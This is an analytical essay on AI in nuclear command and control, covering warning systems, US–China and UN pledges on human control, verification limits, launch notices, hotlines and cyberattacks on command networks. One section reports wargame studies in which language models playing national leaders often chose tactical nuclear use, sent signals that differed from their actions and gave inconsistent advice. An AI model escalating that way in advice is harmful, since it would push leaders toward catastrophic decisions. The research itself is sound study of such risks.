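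Commanders answer that there will always be a human in the loop. Neuman's reason is that if the data going into an AI system are corrupted, nobody can tell from the output. But a person who sees only that output can't tell either, so the safeguard works only if someone can check the original readings or another source. The Defense Innovation Unit's demand for sources and confidence scores addresses part of this problem. The scores are harder to rely on than the sources because nobody has a record of real nuclear attacks to check them against, and Petrov recalled that the Soviet computer rated the reliability of its false alarm as "highest".

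An AI recommendation that nobody can inspect may also bias a leader towards acting, according to SIPRI's *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*. An enemy could try to exploit this by feeding the software false data or fabricating a recording of a rival leader announcing an attack.

Agahi looks for evidence in conventional war. In 2026 the US military used AI to analyse intelligence and find possible targets in Iran, which greatly shortened the process. On 28 February a strike on an elementary school in Minab killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. She treats the strike as a warning about acting on intelligence that nobody has checked properly. The case supports that general point but does not by itself establish that officers deferred to a machine, since people working without AI have also bombed schools on bad intelligence.

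### Less time to decide

AI could lengthen or shorten the time a president has to respond to incoming missiles. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, officers need 8 minutes to assess the warning, and crews need 7 to receive an order and launch. That leaves the president 15 minutes to decide. If software cuts the assessment to 3 minutes, the president has 20.

The president might not get those five minutes. Commanders could use them to present more options, or come to expect a faster answer. AI may also speed up both sides' conventional forces, so that a crisis reaches the nuclear stage before diplomats have time to talk.

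The deadline applies only to a leader who wants to fire before the enemy's missiles land. A country with submarines or mobile launchers that can survive an attack can wait. Shanahan's most worrying scenario is therefore one outside nuclear command, in which AI helps a state find and track a rival's submarines and mobile missiles. A government that feared losing them would have more reason to launch on warning, or to strike first, even if it kept AI out of its own command system. This could matter especially to China, whose deterrent depends heavily on weapons an attacker fails to find.

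### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tried to learn how AI might advise a leader by having it play a leader in simulated crises. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, against each other and against copies of themselves. They played 21 games, totaling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the crisis, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match.

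Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because the simulation imitated accidents by randomly making a move more severe. The models could also make concessions or surrender, but none ever did more than reduce the violence.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. This result bears most directly on nuclear command. Payne cautions that the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the rest of the scenario.

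*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight American and Chinese models on single decisions in 151 scenarios written by specialists. It varied the country and some of the wording and repeated every question five times, producing about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, the models chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of answers and to make nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent, depending on the model. The combined rate of nuclear use and threats averaged 31 percent when the model was advising North Korea and 10 percent when advising the United States.

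GPT-5.2 took part in both experiments, with very different results. This is partly because a game has many turns, and a nuclear strike in any one of them is enough to count the whole game as nuclear. Payne's models also faced an opponent who kept escalating, while Jensen's answered only one question. So neither percentage is a fixed property of the model or a forecast of what it would advise in a real crisis.

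The instability that Jensen and colleagues measured is more useful. All five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation questions, and for 24 percent a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A president would be unlikely to keep an adviser who switched between recommending a nuclear threat and recommending talks when the facts had not changed. However, the researchers had no human answers for comparison, and human experts also disagree about such questions.

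Earlier work found similar behaviour. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes a wargame in which all five models tested were prone to sudden, unpredictable escalation, sometimes to nuclear use. Another study, which Jensen and colleagues cite, found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English.

These experiments are weak evidence about real command systems. No government is known to have given a language model the role it had in these games, and AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that none is likely to. The games did not test the software that sorts missile tracks, which is a different kind of program. A real leader would have advisers, intelligence and a telephone, and could ask for more information, which Jensen's multiple-choice format did not allow. The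 models also faced no consequences for their choices, and newer versions may behave differently. The experiments are relevant to only one part of nuclear command, advice, where they give good reason to test a model many times before using it in a briefing.

### The case for AI in warning

Supporters of AI in early warning can accept nearly all of these criticisms, because they want it for a narrower job, which is to look for reasons to doubt an alarm. The software would have no power to raise one. As Agahi notes, technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms, and machine learning is good at finding odd readings in large amounts of data.

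In the earlier calculation, suppose such a filter threw out nine in ten false alarms and, by mistake, two in a hundred real ones. Most false alarms would never reach the president, and the chance that a remaining alarm was real would rise from 1 percent to about 9 percent. The filter would slightly increase the risk of missing an attack, but a country with submarines at sea can bear that risk more easily than one that depends on missiles in silos.

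The benefit depends on keeping the filter separate from the second sensor, so that one fault cannot cause errors in both. It also depends on how leaders treat the alarms that get through. In this example, ten out of eleven of those alarms would still be false, and a president told that AI had already checked them might be less inclined to wait.

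## Pledges to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons

In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". Software that screens missile alarms would not break this joint US–China pledge, because a president who sees only screened alarms still makes that decision. Few governments dispute that people, not AI, should decide on nuclear use. They disagree about how much of nuclear command a pledge should cover, and nobody has a good way to tell whether a state is keeping one.

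### From Geneva to Lima

Unnamed sources had forecast that Biden and Xi would make a pledge in 2023, but they agreed only to hold talks on AI. The talks, held in Geneva in 2024, achieved little. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted Washington to lift its export controls. McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* gives much the same account. McGuire led policy on AI and China in Biden's National Security Council, so he knew the American side well, but Chinese participants may remember the meeting differently.

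China also declined to join a text on military AI that other governments adopted in Seoul in September 2024. It probably did not object to human control over the use of nuclear weapons, which Xi affirmed in Lima two months later. Beijing may have preferred to deal only with Washington.

The pledge is one sentence in the White House's long summary of the Lima meeting. *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) states that the leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also agreed that militaries should develop AI prudently. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

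Washington and Beijing issued separate accounts of the meeting, and Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024) attributed the agreement to the White House. The two governments signed no joint document that they could consult if they disagreed about its meaning. China is still unlikely to disown the agreement, because a year later the UN General Assembly recorded it as an affirmation by both countries, in a resolution that China did not oppose.

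"Affirmed the need" is also rather weak wording, because a government can agree that something is necessary without promising to do it. Biden had only two months left in office.

### What each wording covers

The United States has accepted a broader formula together with Britain and France. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), made on behalf of all three, reiterates what it calls a long-standing commitment to "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The commitment outlasted Biden's presidency. The three countries made the statement nine months into Trump's second term, and the US delegation referred the First Committee to it three days later, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025).

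"Informing" extends the promise to the warning, assessment and advice that come before a decision, and "executing" extends it to the transmission of the order afterward. AI is most likely to enter nuclear command at these steps. In December 2025, the General Assembly went further and demanded human control and oversight over the whole command system.

| Wording | Warning, assessment and advice | Decision to use | Sending the order | Left open |
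|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China, Lima, 2024 | Not covered | Covered | Not covered | Whether the leader can question what the software reports |
| United States, Britain and France, 2025 | "Critical" actions only | Covered | "Critical" actions only | Which actions are critical |
| General Assembly, 2025 | Covered | Covered | Covered | What counts as control or oversight |

Russia's Perimeter system would probably satisfy the Lima sentence, because the duty officers in its bunker still choose whether to fire. But it might not satisfy the wording of the Western formula, because the system determines without human help whether the country is under nuclear attack and whether the General Staff has stopped answering. It would be hard to deny that these determinations are critical to informing the decision.

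None of the wordings addresses the case of a person who always follows the machine. An officer who approves every recommendation within seconds counts as "involved", and a president who does the same counts as having made the decision. A pledge could close part of this gap by banning launch orders based on a warning that people have been unable to check against readings from outside the software. This would limit how far a military could merge its sensors into one system, and the checks would take time that a president may not have.

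### The vote in the General Assembly

Mexico drafted the UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) and consulted other governments on it from July 2025. In the final text, member states warned that AI could distort the information on which leaders act and shorten the time they have to respond. They urged the nuclear powers to publish policies stating that AI systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to tell other governments how they put those policies into practice. The resolution is not legally binding.

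The Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Russia, the United States, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted in favour, though most have said that humans will keep the decision to use nuclear weapons. Egypt, which supported the resolution, complained that Mexico had given up much of its original ambition in an effort to win over the nuclear powers, which still did not support it.

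The United States, Britain and France said that the text did not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits of AI. The benefits it mentions concern disarmament, such as better verification, and not the detection of missiles. Countries without nuclear weapons had similar concerns. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. Switzerland voted in favour but wanted more on how AI could reduce the risk of nuclear war. The Swiss delegate also said that the text did not address what is specific to human control of nuclear weapons, and that one paragraph seemed to confuse the weaknesses of any digital system with those of AI.

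India said that humans would make any decision to use its nuclear weapons. It abstained because it thought AI might improve nuclear command and did not want the Assembly to stigmatize a whole technology.

In 2024 the United States and China sponsored each other's General Assembly resolutions on AI, and the United States supported a resolution on AI in the military. According to *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025), the United States voted against a similar military resolution in 2025, saying it could lead to a "global governance regime" with central control over a critical technology. The Trump administration kept the commitment it had inherited to human control of nuclear weapons, but rejected other countries' attempts to extend that commitment to all countries in writing.

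China's reasons are less clear. The day before the committee vote, its delegate spoke only about a Japanese resolution on disarmament. He objected to uniform measures for nuclear transparency and said each country should disclose what suits its own conditions. The same objection could explain China's abstention on the AI resolution, which called on nuclear powers to publish their doctrines. China would also have found it awkward to vote against a text that cited China's own Lima affirmation as an example for others.

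The Assembly approved the broader resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to a United Nations summary of the meeting. China, Britain and France neither opposed it nor abstained. The nuclear resolution was far more divisive, even though it called for something most nuclear powers say they already do. This is partly because the broader resolution mainly called on governments to exchange views.

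The Assembly also put the subject on its agenda for the session that opened in September 2026. RSIS sees this continuing discussion as the resolution's main achievement. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, is more doubtful, citing great-power rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states.

### Russia's objections

Russia's delegate told the committee on 30 October 2025 that it was counterproductive to separate AI in nuclear command from broader questions of strategic stability, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). He said discussions of the issue should take place mainly among states with nuclear weapons because they touch on extremely sensitive matters. He also called the resolution premature, arguing that governments had not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human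 control" means, so any commitment would be speculative and open to different readings.

Russia's point about definitions has some merit, because the existing pledges differ on everything except the final decision. But Russia does not always insist on definitions. In Shenzhen, Putin committed to maintaining strategic stability, a term the declaration does not define. Russia could also have proposed a definition of human control, or published its own policy, instead of urging other delegations to vote no.

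Russia wants to keep the subject among nuclear-armed states. That doesn't rule out a three-way pledge and might even favour one, since the Shenzhen dialogue would be such a forum. The link to strategic stability is a bigger problem, because Russia uses that heading to bring in American missile defences. If Russia insists on treating AI and missile defences together, a sentence on AI may have to wait for progress on Golden Dome.

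Russia's conduct elsewhere suggests that it welcomes diplomacy on AI as long as it doesn't cover the Russian armed forces. On 25 November 2026, six days after the summit, Kommersant reported that another committee of the General Assembly had adopted a Russian resolution on governing AI, by 79 votes to 57 with 42 abstentions. The resolution calls for respect for human rights throughout the life of an AI system and leaves out military uses. A few days earlier, Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026) reported on Moscow's resistance to rules for autonomous weapons.

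Russian officials have not said which systems they want to protect. Perimeter and the uncrewed Poseidon torpedo are obvious candidates, and a broad pledge would raise questions about both. The Lima wording would raise far fewer, and there is no public sign that Russia plans to let a machine decide on a launch, so its reluctance to back even that wording is harder to explain. Russia may see little reason to give the United States and China a pledge they want without getting something on missile defence in return.

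### AI in the Trump–Xi talks of 2026

AI was on the agenda when Trump went to Beijing in May. McGuire wrote before the visit that the two governments were reportedly considering regular talks on AI safety. He thought China would use the talks to seek access to American technology, and he wanted Washington to confine them to safety while tightening export controls. Singer was more hopeful because Chinese laboratories had started to test their own models for extreme risks. He suggested that the two countries start by comparing their testing methods.

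Both were thinking mainly of what people might do with commercial models, such as attacking banks or developing a biological weapon, and neither proposed nuclear command as a main subject for the visit. When Trump and Xi met again in September, they talked about "superintelligence", and in Shenzhen Trump said they agreed that guardrails for AI were good. Those guardrails could concern hackers and chatbots without covering nuclear weapons.

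No renewal of the Lima statement is known to have come from either the May or the September meeting. The statement has not lapsed, since it had no end date and neither government has withdrawn it. A renewal would still have been useful, because Biden is the only American president to have affirmed it with Xi. Trump's officials have restated the broader Western commitment at the UN, but they did so with allies, not to China.

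### Why nobody can count software

Arms control inspectors rely on weapons being large and hard to move or copy. To cheat on New START, a government would have had to build extra warheads, put them somewhere and hope that inspectors chose a different missile to check.

None of this works for a program. The same computers could run one version during an inspection and another the next day, with no visible difference from outside. A button marked "approve" does not show whether the system would wait for someone to press it. To prove that it would, the inspected country would have to open the code and networks of its nuclear command, which would show a rival where to attack them. Even complete access would not be enough if the software were a modern AI model that its own makers could not fully explain. Inspecting the computer also would not reveal whether the officer using it is willing to disagree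 with it.

McGuire considers any agreement with China on AI safety impossible to verify and doubts that Beijing would keep one. An agreement on AI in nuclear command would probably also be impossible to verify through the kind of checking that New START allowed.

One weaker check, proposed by the General Assembly, is for governments to publish their policies and explain how they carry them out. A false statement would be hard to expose, but officials would at least have to decide what the policy is, and outsiders could compare the published policy with budgets, contracts and later remarks by generals. Publishing would be a bigger step for China than for the United States. A SIPRI survey by Lora Saalman found that China has released little official information on its nuclear command, while the United States has published a great deal, according to EUNPD's *E-newsletter* (2026), a bulletin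 from a European network of disarmament think tanks.

Governments could also tell each other how they test software before using it. For commercial AI, Singer recommends that each side explain how it organizes "red teams", groups that deliberately try to make a model misbehave, without revealing the methods they use to extract sensitive data. Perry World House points out that companies have already published some of their testing standards, so an agreement could refer to those standards more easily than to a secret military programme. For nuclear command, each country might describe the kinds of faults it looks for in warning software. The others would learn whether it takes the problem seriously, though they could not confirm the results.

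A state could test how readily its own crews defer to a machine, which would give its president information that no pledge can provide. Suppose commanders plant 60 false alarms in exercises, each with a confident recommendation from the software, and a crew rejects them all. A crew that accepted one false alarm in twenty on average would have only about a 5 percent chance (0.95⁶⁰) of doing this, so the commanders could be fairly sure that their crew accepts fewer, at least in exercises. Crews that suspect a drill may be more sceptical than they would be in a real crisis, and a rival government would have to take the results on trust.

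Russia would resist starting with such methods. At the same meeting in October 2025, its delegate opposed a UN group of experts on verifying nuclear disarmament, arguing that nobody can design verification before negotiating the agreement it would serve. This objection and the demand for definitions before any commitment on AI leave very little that officials could begin work on.

### Easy to agree, and worth how much?

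Perry World House thinks AI in nuclear command may offer more room for agreement than other questions about AI or nuclear weapons. Concern about military AI has already led governments to cooperate a little outside traditional arms control. China is also one of the two leading AI powers, whereas it has by far the fewest warheads of the three countries. A human control pledge would not require anyone to settle how many weapons China may have, which is the problem that defeats equal limits.

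The usual objection is that AI changes too quickly for any agreement to last. Perry World House answers that how fast armed forces can adopt new technology matters more than how fast the technology changes. Militaries adopt new systems slowly, so an agreement reached now would apply while their practices are still unsettled. This argument is fairly persuasive for the warning network, which takes years to replace, but less so for language models, which an analyst can start using in an afternoon.

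McGuire accepts that the Lima pledge was easy to reach, and he calls it sensible and important. But he says that nuclear weapons are probably "a class of one", the only military field in which both countries would willingly give up the advantages of AI. They could agree because neither had wanted a machine to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. If he is right, success here would be a poor guide to the prospects for rules on AI in conventional war.

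The UN vote suggests that agreement on this subject may not be easy, but it is not conclusive. The nuclear powers were voting on a text drafted by a non-nuclear state, and they might have disliked its language on disarmament in any case. The three leaders could leave that language out of a one-sentence pledge of their own. The United States and China have already agreed on one. Russia has not, which is consistent with the explanation that Russian reluctance kept AI out of the Shenzhen declaration.

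Sceptics reply that a pledge has no effect if it doesn't require governments to give anything up. This is largely true of the Lima wording today, since no government has announced a plan that it would rule out. But the pledge could become harder to keep. A state that feared losing its leaders in a first strike might come to want automatic retaliation, and Schwartz and Horowitz have argued that automation could make nuclear threats more believable. A government that had made the pledge would then have to break it openly or keep the new system secret, and a secret system would not deter anyone. Officers and engineers who opposed the change could also cite the pledge, though it is uncertain how much this would help, given how little the 2022 statement on nuclear war did to prevent nuclear threats.

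The Western formula would require bigger concessions from the start, because it covers warning and advice, where militaries want to use AI. If all three countries adopted it, China would be making a promise about the early-warning network it is now building, and Russia would have to consider whether Perimeter complies. For the same reasons, it would be much harder to negotiate than the Lima sentence. A three-way version of Lima would commit Washington and Beijing to nothing new, so its value would depend almost entirely on getting Russia to sign.

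## Launch notices, data exchange and hotlines

Russia already has agreements with both the United States and China on advance notice of missile tests, but the United States and China have no such agreement with each other. The dialogue promised in Shenzhen could produce one without limiting any weapons. It could also cover data exchange, hotlines and attacks on nuclear command networks.

### How a launch notice works

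For the first few minutes of flight, a test missile looks much like an attacking one to a warning satellite. A notice lets the officers on duty compare what they see with what they were told to expect. Suppose Russia tells Washington to expect one launch from the Barents Sea on or after Tuesday, with an impact area in Kamchatka. If sensors detect one missile leaving that sea on Wednesday and heading for Kamchatka, the officers have good reason to treat it as a test. If sensors detect four missiles, or one heading over the Arctic towards America, the activity does not match the notice.

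A launch notice must also reach the radar crews. In 1995 Russian officers mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a missile fired from an American submarine. By most accounts Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the crews.

Washington and Moscow took 17 years to agree on notice of all long-range launches. Under a 1971 agreement, they had to announce only launches that went beyond their own territory and towards each other. From 1972 they also had to warn ships and aircraft away from danger areas at sea, but didn't have to say the danger was a missile. In 1982 Ronald Reagan proposed notice of every long-range launch, and negotiators drafted rules for it as part of a larger strategic arms treaty. In May 1988 the Americans suggested signing those rules separately, and the two foreign ministers did so on May 31, according to the U.S. Department of State's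 *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches*.

The table compares that agreement with the one Russia and China signed on 13 October 2009, based on *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026).

| | United States and Russia (1988) | Russia and China (2009) |
|---|---|---|
| Launches covered | All intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles | Missiles with a range above 2,000 km, if fired in listed directions; all space launches |
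| Notice | At least 24 hours | 24 hours to 30 days |
| Contents | Date, launch area, impact area | Date, time, launch area, type of vehicle; for missiles, impact area |
| Valid for | 4 days | 14 days |
| Report afterwards | None | Within 48 hours |
| Launches a side may keep quiet about | None | Two missile launches a year |
| Duration | Unlimited | Until 16 December 2030 |

The 1988 terms leave room for secrecy. For a launch from a submarine, a government only has to name the sea, bay or quarter of an ocean where the launch will take place, and it can make the declared impact area as large as it likes. Messages pass between Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres in Washington and Moscow, which have their own translators and experts. Russia says it kept sending notices after it suspended New START in 2023. In November 2024 it notified Washington before firing a new missile, the Oreshnik, at a target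 in Ukraine.

Moscow sought the 2009 agreement because China fires most of its intercontinental test missiles north or north-east, towards Russia. The agreement covers Chinese launches in directions from west through north to north-east, so China does not have to tell Russia about a missile it fires south-east into the Pacific. No agreement requires China to tell the United States about such a launch either.

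### China's test of 6 July 2026

China fired such a missile, carrying a dummy warhead, from a nuclear-powered submarine at 12:01 p.m. Beijing time on 6 July, according to Xinhua's *Chinese navy conducts test launch of strategic missile by submarine* (2026). The missile flew about 7,300 kilometres from the South China Sea and came down between Kiribati and Tuvalu. China had never before launched a submarine missile into international waters. Warnings to ships and aircraft suggest that it also planned a launch from the Bohai Sea, over Japan, but called it off.

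The United States and Japan heard of China's SLBM test only hours beforehand, while Australia had about 23 hours' notice, according to *China's SLBM Test Underscores the Importance of a Ballistic Missile Launch Notification* (Rodgers, Lin and Li, 2026). New Zealand's foreign minister also spoke of "hours". The Asia Society says Papua New Guinea and Taiwan were notified too.

A State Department official complained that China's notice came late, lacked detail and fell well short of what the other four recognized nuclear powers do (Martina, 2026, *US criticizes China for short notice ahead of missile test*). A Chinese defence ministry spokesman, however, said that notifying "relevant countries" had demonstrated the armed forces' openness (Xinhua, 2026, *China's advance notification of submarine missile launch test shows openness, transparency*).

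Part of the dispute is about which standard applies. The Hague Code of Conduct, a political agreement with 145 participating countries, calls for notices before missile and space launches. China has never joined it. Rodgers and colleagues write that the code requires at least 24 hours' notice. *China Tests Submarine-Launched Missile in Pacific* (Liang, 2026) says the code contains no such rule, although its members have privately recommended one. Liang is probably right, because the passage that Alberque and colleagues quote from the code lists what a notice should contain and mentions no number of hours. On 11 August the United States and 40 other countries called for at least 24 hours' notice, the minimum China has already accepted with Russia.

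For a warning centre, missing details can matter more than short notice. Officers can use a precise message that arrives three hours before a launch, but they can't match a missile to a message that omits the launch area or the direction. China also left out details when it gave notice of its previous Pacific test, of a land-based missile in September 2024. Australian defence officials heard of "a planned activity" the evening before but could not get specifics, according to the Taipei Times (2025). Washington still called that notice a "good thing", according to Mothership's *US confirms China gave advance notice of ICBM test fire* (2024). It was more critical in 2026, when it had even less time.

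Some critics would have objected however much notice they received. New Zealand complained that the missile had landed in the South Pacific's nuclear-free zone, and the prime minister of the Solomon Islands wanted no country, including America, to test missiles in the region.

### Why an agreement looks easy

The article that RIA Novosti's sister site translated does not explain why Heather Williams ranked launch notification as the easiest result to reach, but some reasons are fairly obvious. Two of the three pairs of countries already have such an agreement, so negotiators have texts to copy. China and the United States also notified each other of intercontinental missile tests in September and November 2024, according to Zhou Bo, the retired Chinese officer. Neither side would need inspectors, because its own satellites would reveal the other's unannounced launches.

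China evidently sees a downside to giving proper notice, though Rodgers and colleagues, who work at the same think tank as Williams, see none. Alberque and colleagues think Beijing may fear that a day's warning would let American ships and aircraft get into position to record the test. That is a real drawback, but China already issues public warnings to ships and aircraft before many launches, and the Americans can read those too. China also needs an agreement with Washington less than one with Moscow, since American tests in the Pacific do not threaten its territory.

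Beijing also suspects that the United States would take more risks near China's coast if accidents became less dangerous. This worry is harder to address because better wording in an agreement cannot remove it.

Zhou favours an agreement but objects to Golden Dome. In his commentary, he argues that launch notices work only if they serve to prevent false alarms and not to help an enemy shoot missiles down. The objection has some force. Nobody would announce a real attack, so a test notice would not help anyone intercept one, but recordings of many tests could help engineers design better interceptors. An American promise not to test interceptors against announced Chinese launches would address only a small part of this concern.

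The Nuclear Threat Initiative wanted Washington and Beijing to start talks on a two-way agreement on launch notices. Alberque and colleagues also prefer this to a three-way agreement, because they expect Russia to insist on including Britain and France. With a US–China agreement, each pair of the three countries would have one, and little would be lost without a single text covering all three. In unofficial meetings, Chinese participants have sometimes argued that launch notices should come only as part of wider arms control. The Soviet Union took much the same position in the early 1980s, then dropped it and signed a launch-notice agreement within weeks of doing so.

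### What openness costs a small force

China itself reportedly suggested transparency before the summit. The mildest form is to state the size of the stockpile. A government could go further and disclose how many warheads are deployed, which missiles carry them and where the bases are. It could also describe its doctrine, meaning when and how it would use the weapons.

A country with a small force gives up more at each step. If an enemy's estimate could be off by 200 warheads, that is about a third of China's stockpile but only a twentieth of the American one, so China would remove more uncertainty, relative to its stockpile, by stating a total. Listing bases is even more sensitive. If a list helped an enemy find 40 more mobile launchers, it would expose 40 percent of a force of 100 but only 4 percent of a force of 1,000.

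China talks freely about its promise not to use nuclear weapons first, but practical details can be riskier to disclose. If a country keeps its warheads in depots and discloses that crews need twelve hours to mount them, an enemy knows how long it has to destroy the depots. The United States would lose less from a similar disclosure because it always has armed submarines at sea. This helps explain why China, as Alberque and colleagues observed, has generally supported statements of principle in talks among the five recognized nuclear powers but resisted exchanging operational details.

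Some exchanges avoid the problem. Every year since 1992, through repeated crises, India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of nuclear facilities that both have promised not to attack. Zhou suggests that China, Russia and the United States do the same. Washington and Moscow still apply a 1989 agreement to give 14 days' notice of one major heavy-bomber exercise each year. China could give similar notice without revealing how many weapons it has.

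In 2000 the American and Russian presidents agreed to a far more ambitious exchange, a centre in Moscow where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would share data from their warning systems around the clock. An officer who saw a puzzling signal could have asked a colleague from the other country what it was. The centre never opened. The two governments argued over money, taxes, legal liability and missile defence, and missile defence would very probably divide them again.

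### Hotlines and unanswered calls

Washington and Beijing already have several hotlines. They have had one between their leaders since 1998 and one between their defence ministries since 2008, and they added others for space and cyber security in 2015. China first initiated a call on the defence line in 2019.

In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States, Chinese officials refused to answer American calls. In AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the leadership has settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer".

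An unanswered hotline call can do more harm than a broken line. Engineers can usually tell when equipment has failed, but a caller who gets no answer can't tell whether the other government is preparing to act or its officials are still waiting for instructions. China has cut military contacts to show displeasure, as it did in August 2022, so it is most likely to leave calls unanswered in a crisis.

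A country that launches a missile by accident may not use a hotline to say so. In March 2022 India accidentally launched a cruise missile that flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan. India had hotlines to Pakistan but didn't use them, and it acknowledged the accident two days later at a press conference.

Authorizing duty officers in advance to send a few kinds of factual message, such as "this launch was an accident", would help more than new equipment, which would solve none of these problems. The centres in Washington and Moscow already handle routine notices, so each side regularly finds out whether the other is reading its messages. A US–Chinese launch agreement could give those two countries the same regular check. Alberque and colleagues also want to revive a working group on crisis communications that the US and Chinese militaries set up in 2020.

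### Attacks on nuclear command networks

AI could make a quick answer more important. In September 2026, two participants in a long-running US–Chinese dialogue on AI and security, Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai, published proposals for handling incidents involving autonomous systems. If one country's defensive AI responded automatically to suspicious activity on a network, the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone had worked out what happened. If the network belonged to nuclear command, leaders might have only minutes to decide whether a rival had attacked them.

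Sisson proposed that only humans be allowed to order an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command or vital infrastructure. Jiang proposed banning autonomous AI attacks on nuclear command systems and setting up a military hotline for AI incidents. He also wanted a common definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries could not use the term for different degrees of autonomy.

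Under either rule, a person could still order an attack on nuclear command. The victim would see the intrusion but could not tell whether a human had approved it. A government that had ordered the attack could call the hotline and blame its software. If the other side answered, the call might still allow time for an investigation.

A ban on all cyberattacks against nuclear command would go further. The case for one is strong, because a government that found intruders in its network might fear that they could block its launch orders, and might act before they did. But spies and saboteurs use the same access. If the ban allowed spying, a government that found an intruder still wouldn't know whether it planned sabotage, and no intelligence service would willingly accept a ban on spying that cost it its view of a rival's preparations for war. The *South China Morning Post* listed an agreement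 against cyberattacks among the less likely outcomes in Shenzhen. Zhou wants common standards for protecting command networks. These would be easier to agree on, though each country would hesitate to show the others how its defences work.

The 1971 US–Soviet agreement set a more modest precedent by requiring each side to tell the other immediately about signs of interference with its missile warning systems. Reporting an intrusion would reveal that a state had detected it, but would also give the other government a chance to stop an operation that had gone wrong.

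AsiaOne reports that neither government has publicly endorsed the September proposals. In China, the foreign ministry's arms control department handles AI, while the US divides the subject among several agencies. A Chinese diplomat who wanted to discuss the proposals would have no obvious American counterpart.

### The record of small measures

The five recognized nuclear powers have discussed such measures for years. Britain suggested the talks in 2008 and hosted the first meeting in 2009. American, British and French officials have used them ever since to urge China to join the Hague Code, without success. Kimball, who sees no tangible results from these talks, wrote for the Arms Control Association that the promise of a dialogue in Shenzhen was "useful but woefully insufficient".

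The review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in May 2026 ended without an agreed document, even though its chair had cut the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles, Perry World House notes. This failure is only weak evidence about the Shenzhen dialogue, because the conference needed consensus among all participating countries, while a launch agreement would need only two. China's conduct around the conference is better evidence of its intentions. Its diplomats there cited the 2024 launch notice as proof of transparency, but less than two months later China gave the United States only a few hours' warning of a launch.

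Supporters of small measures can point to some that rivals have kept up for decades. In 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed while flying low past an American aircraft carrier off Norway. The two navies later negotiated rules for such encounters in under seven months, signed them in 1972 and still apply them. Alberque and colleagues conclude that narrow agreements last if both sides fear the same accident, while broad and intrusive ones tend to fail.

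That record partly reflects how little the lasting agreements demand. Nobody can show that any of them prevented a war, and some have worked badly. India and Pakistan accuse each other of failing to send notices required by their 2005 launch agreement. China accepted rules for encounters with American ships and aircraft in 2014 and 2015, then refused to apply them in waters it claims as its own. It appears to have seen an advantage in keeping encounters there dangerous.

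Missile tests may be different, because China is building its own early-warning network. Chinese officers will increasingly have to judge within minutes whether an American launch is a test. If China also adopts launch on warning, mistaking a test for an attack could lead it to fire, so it would need American launch notices at least as much as Washington needs Chinese ones.
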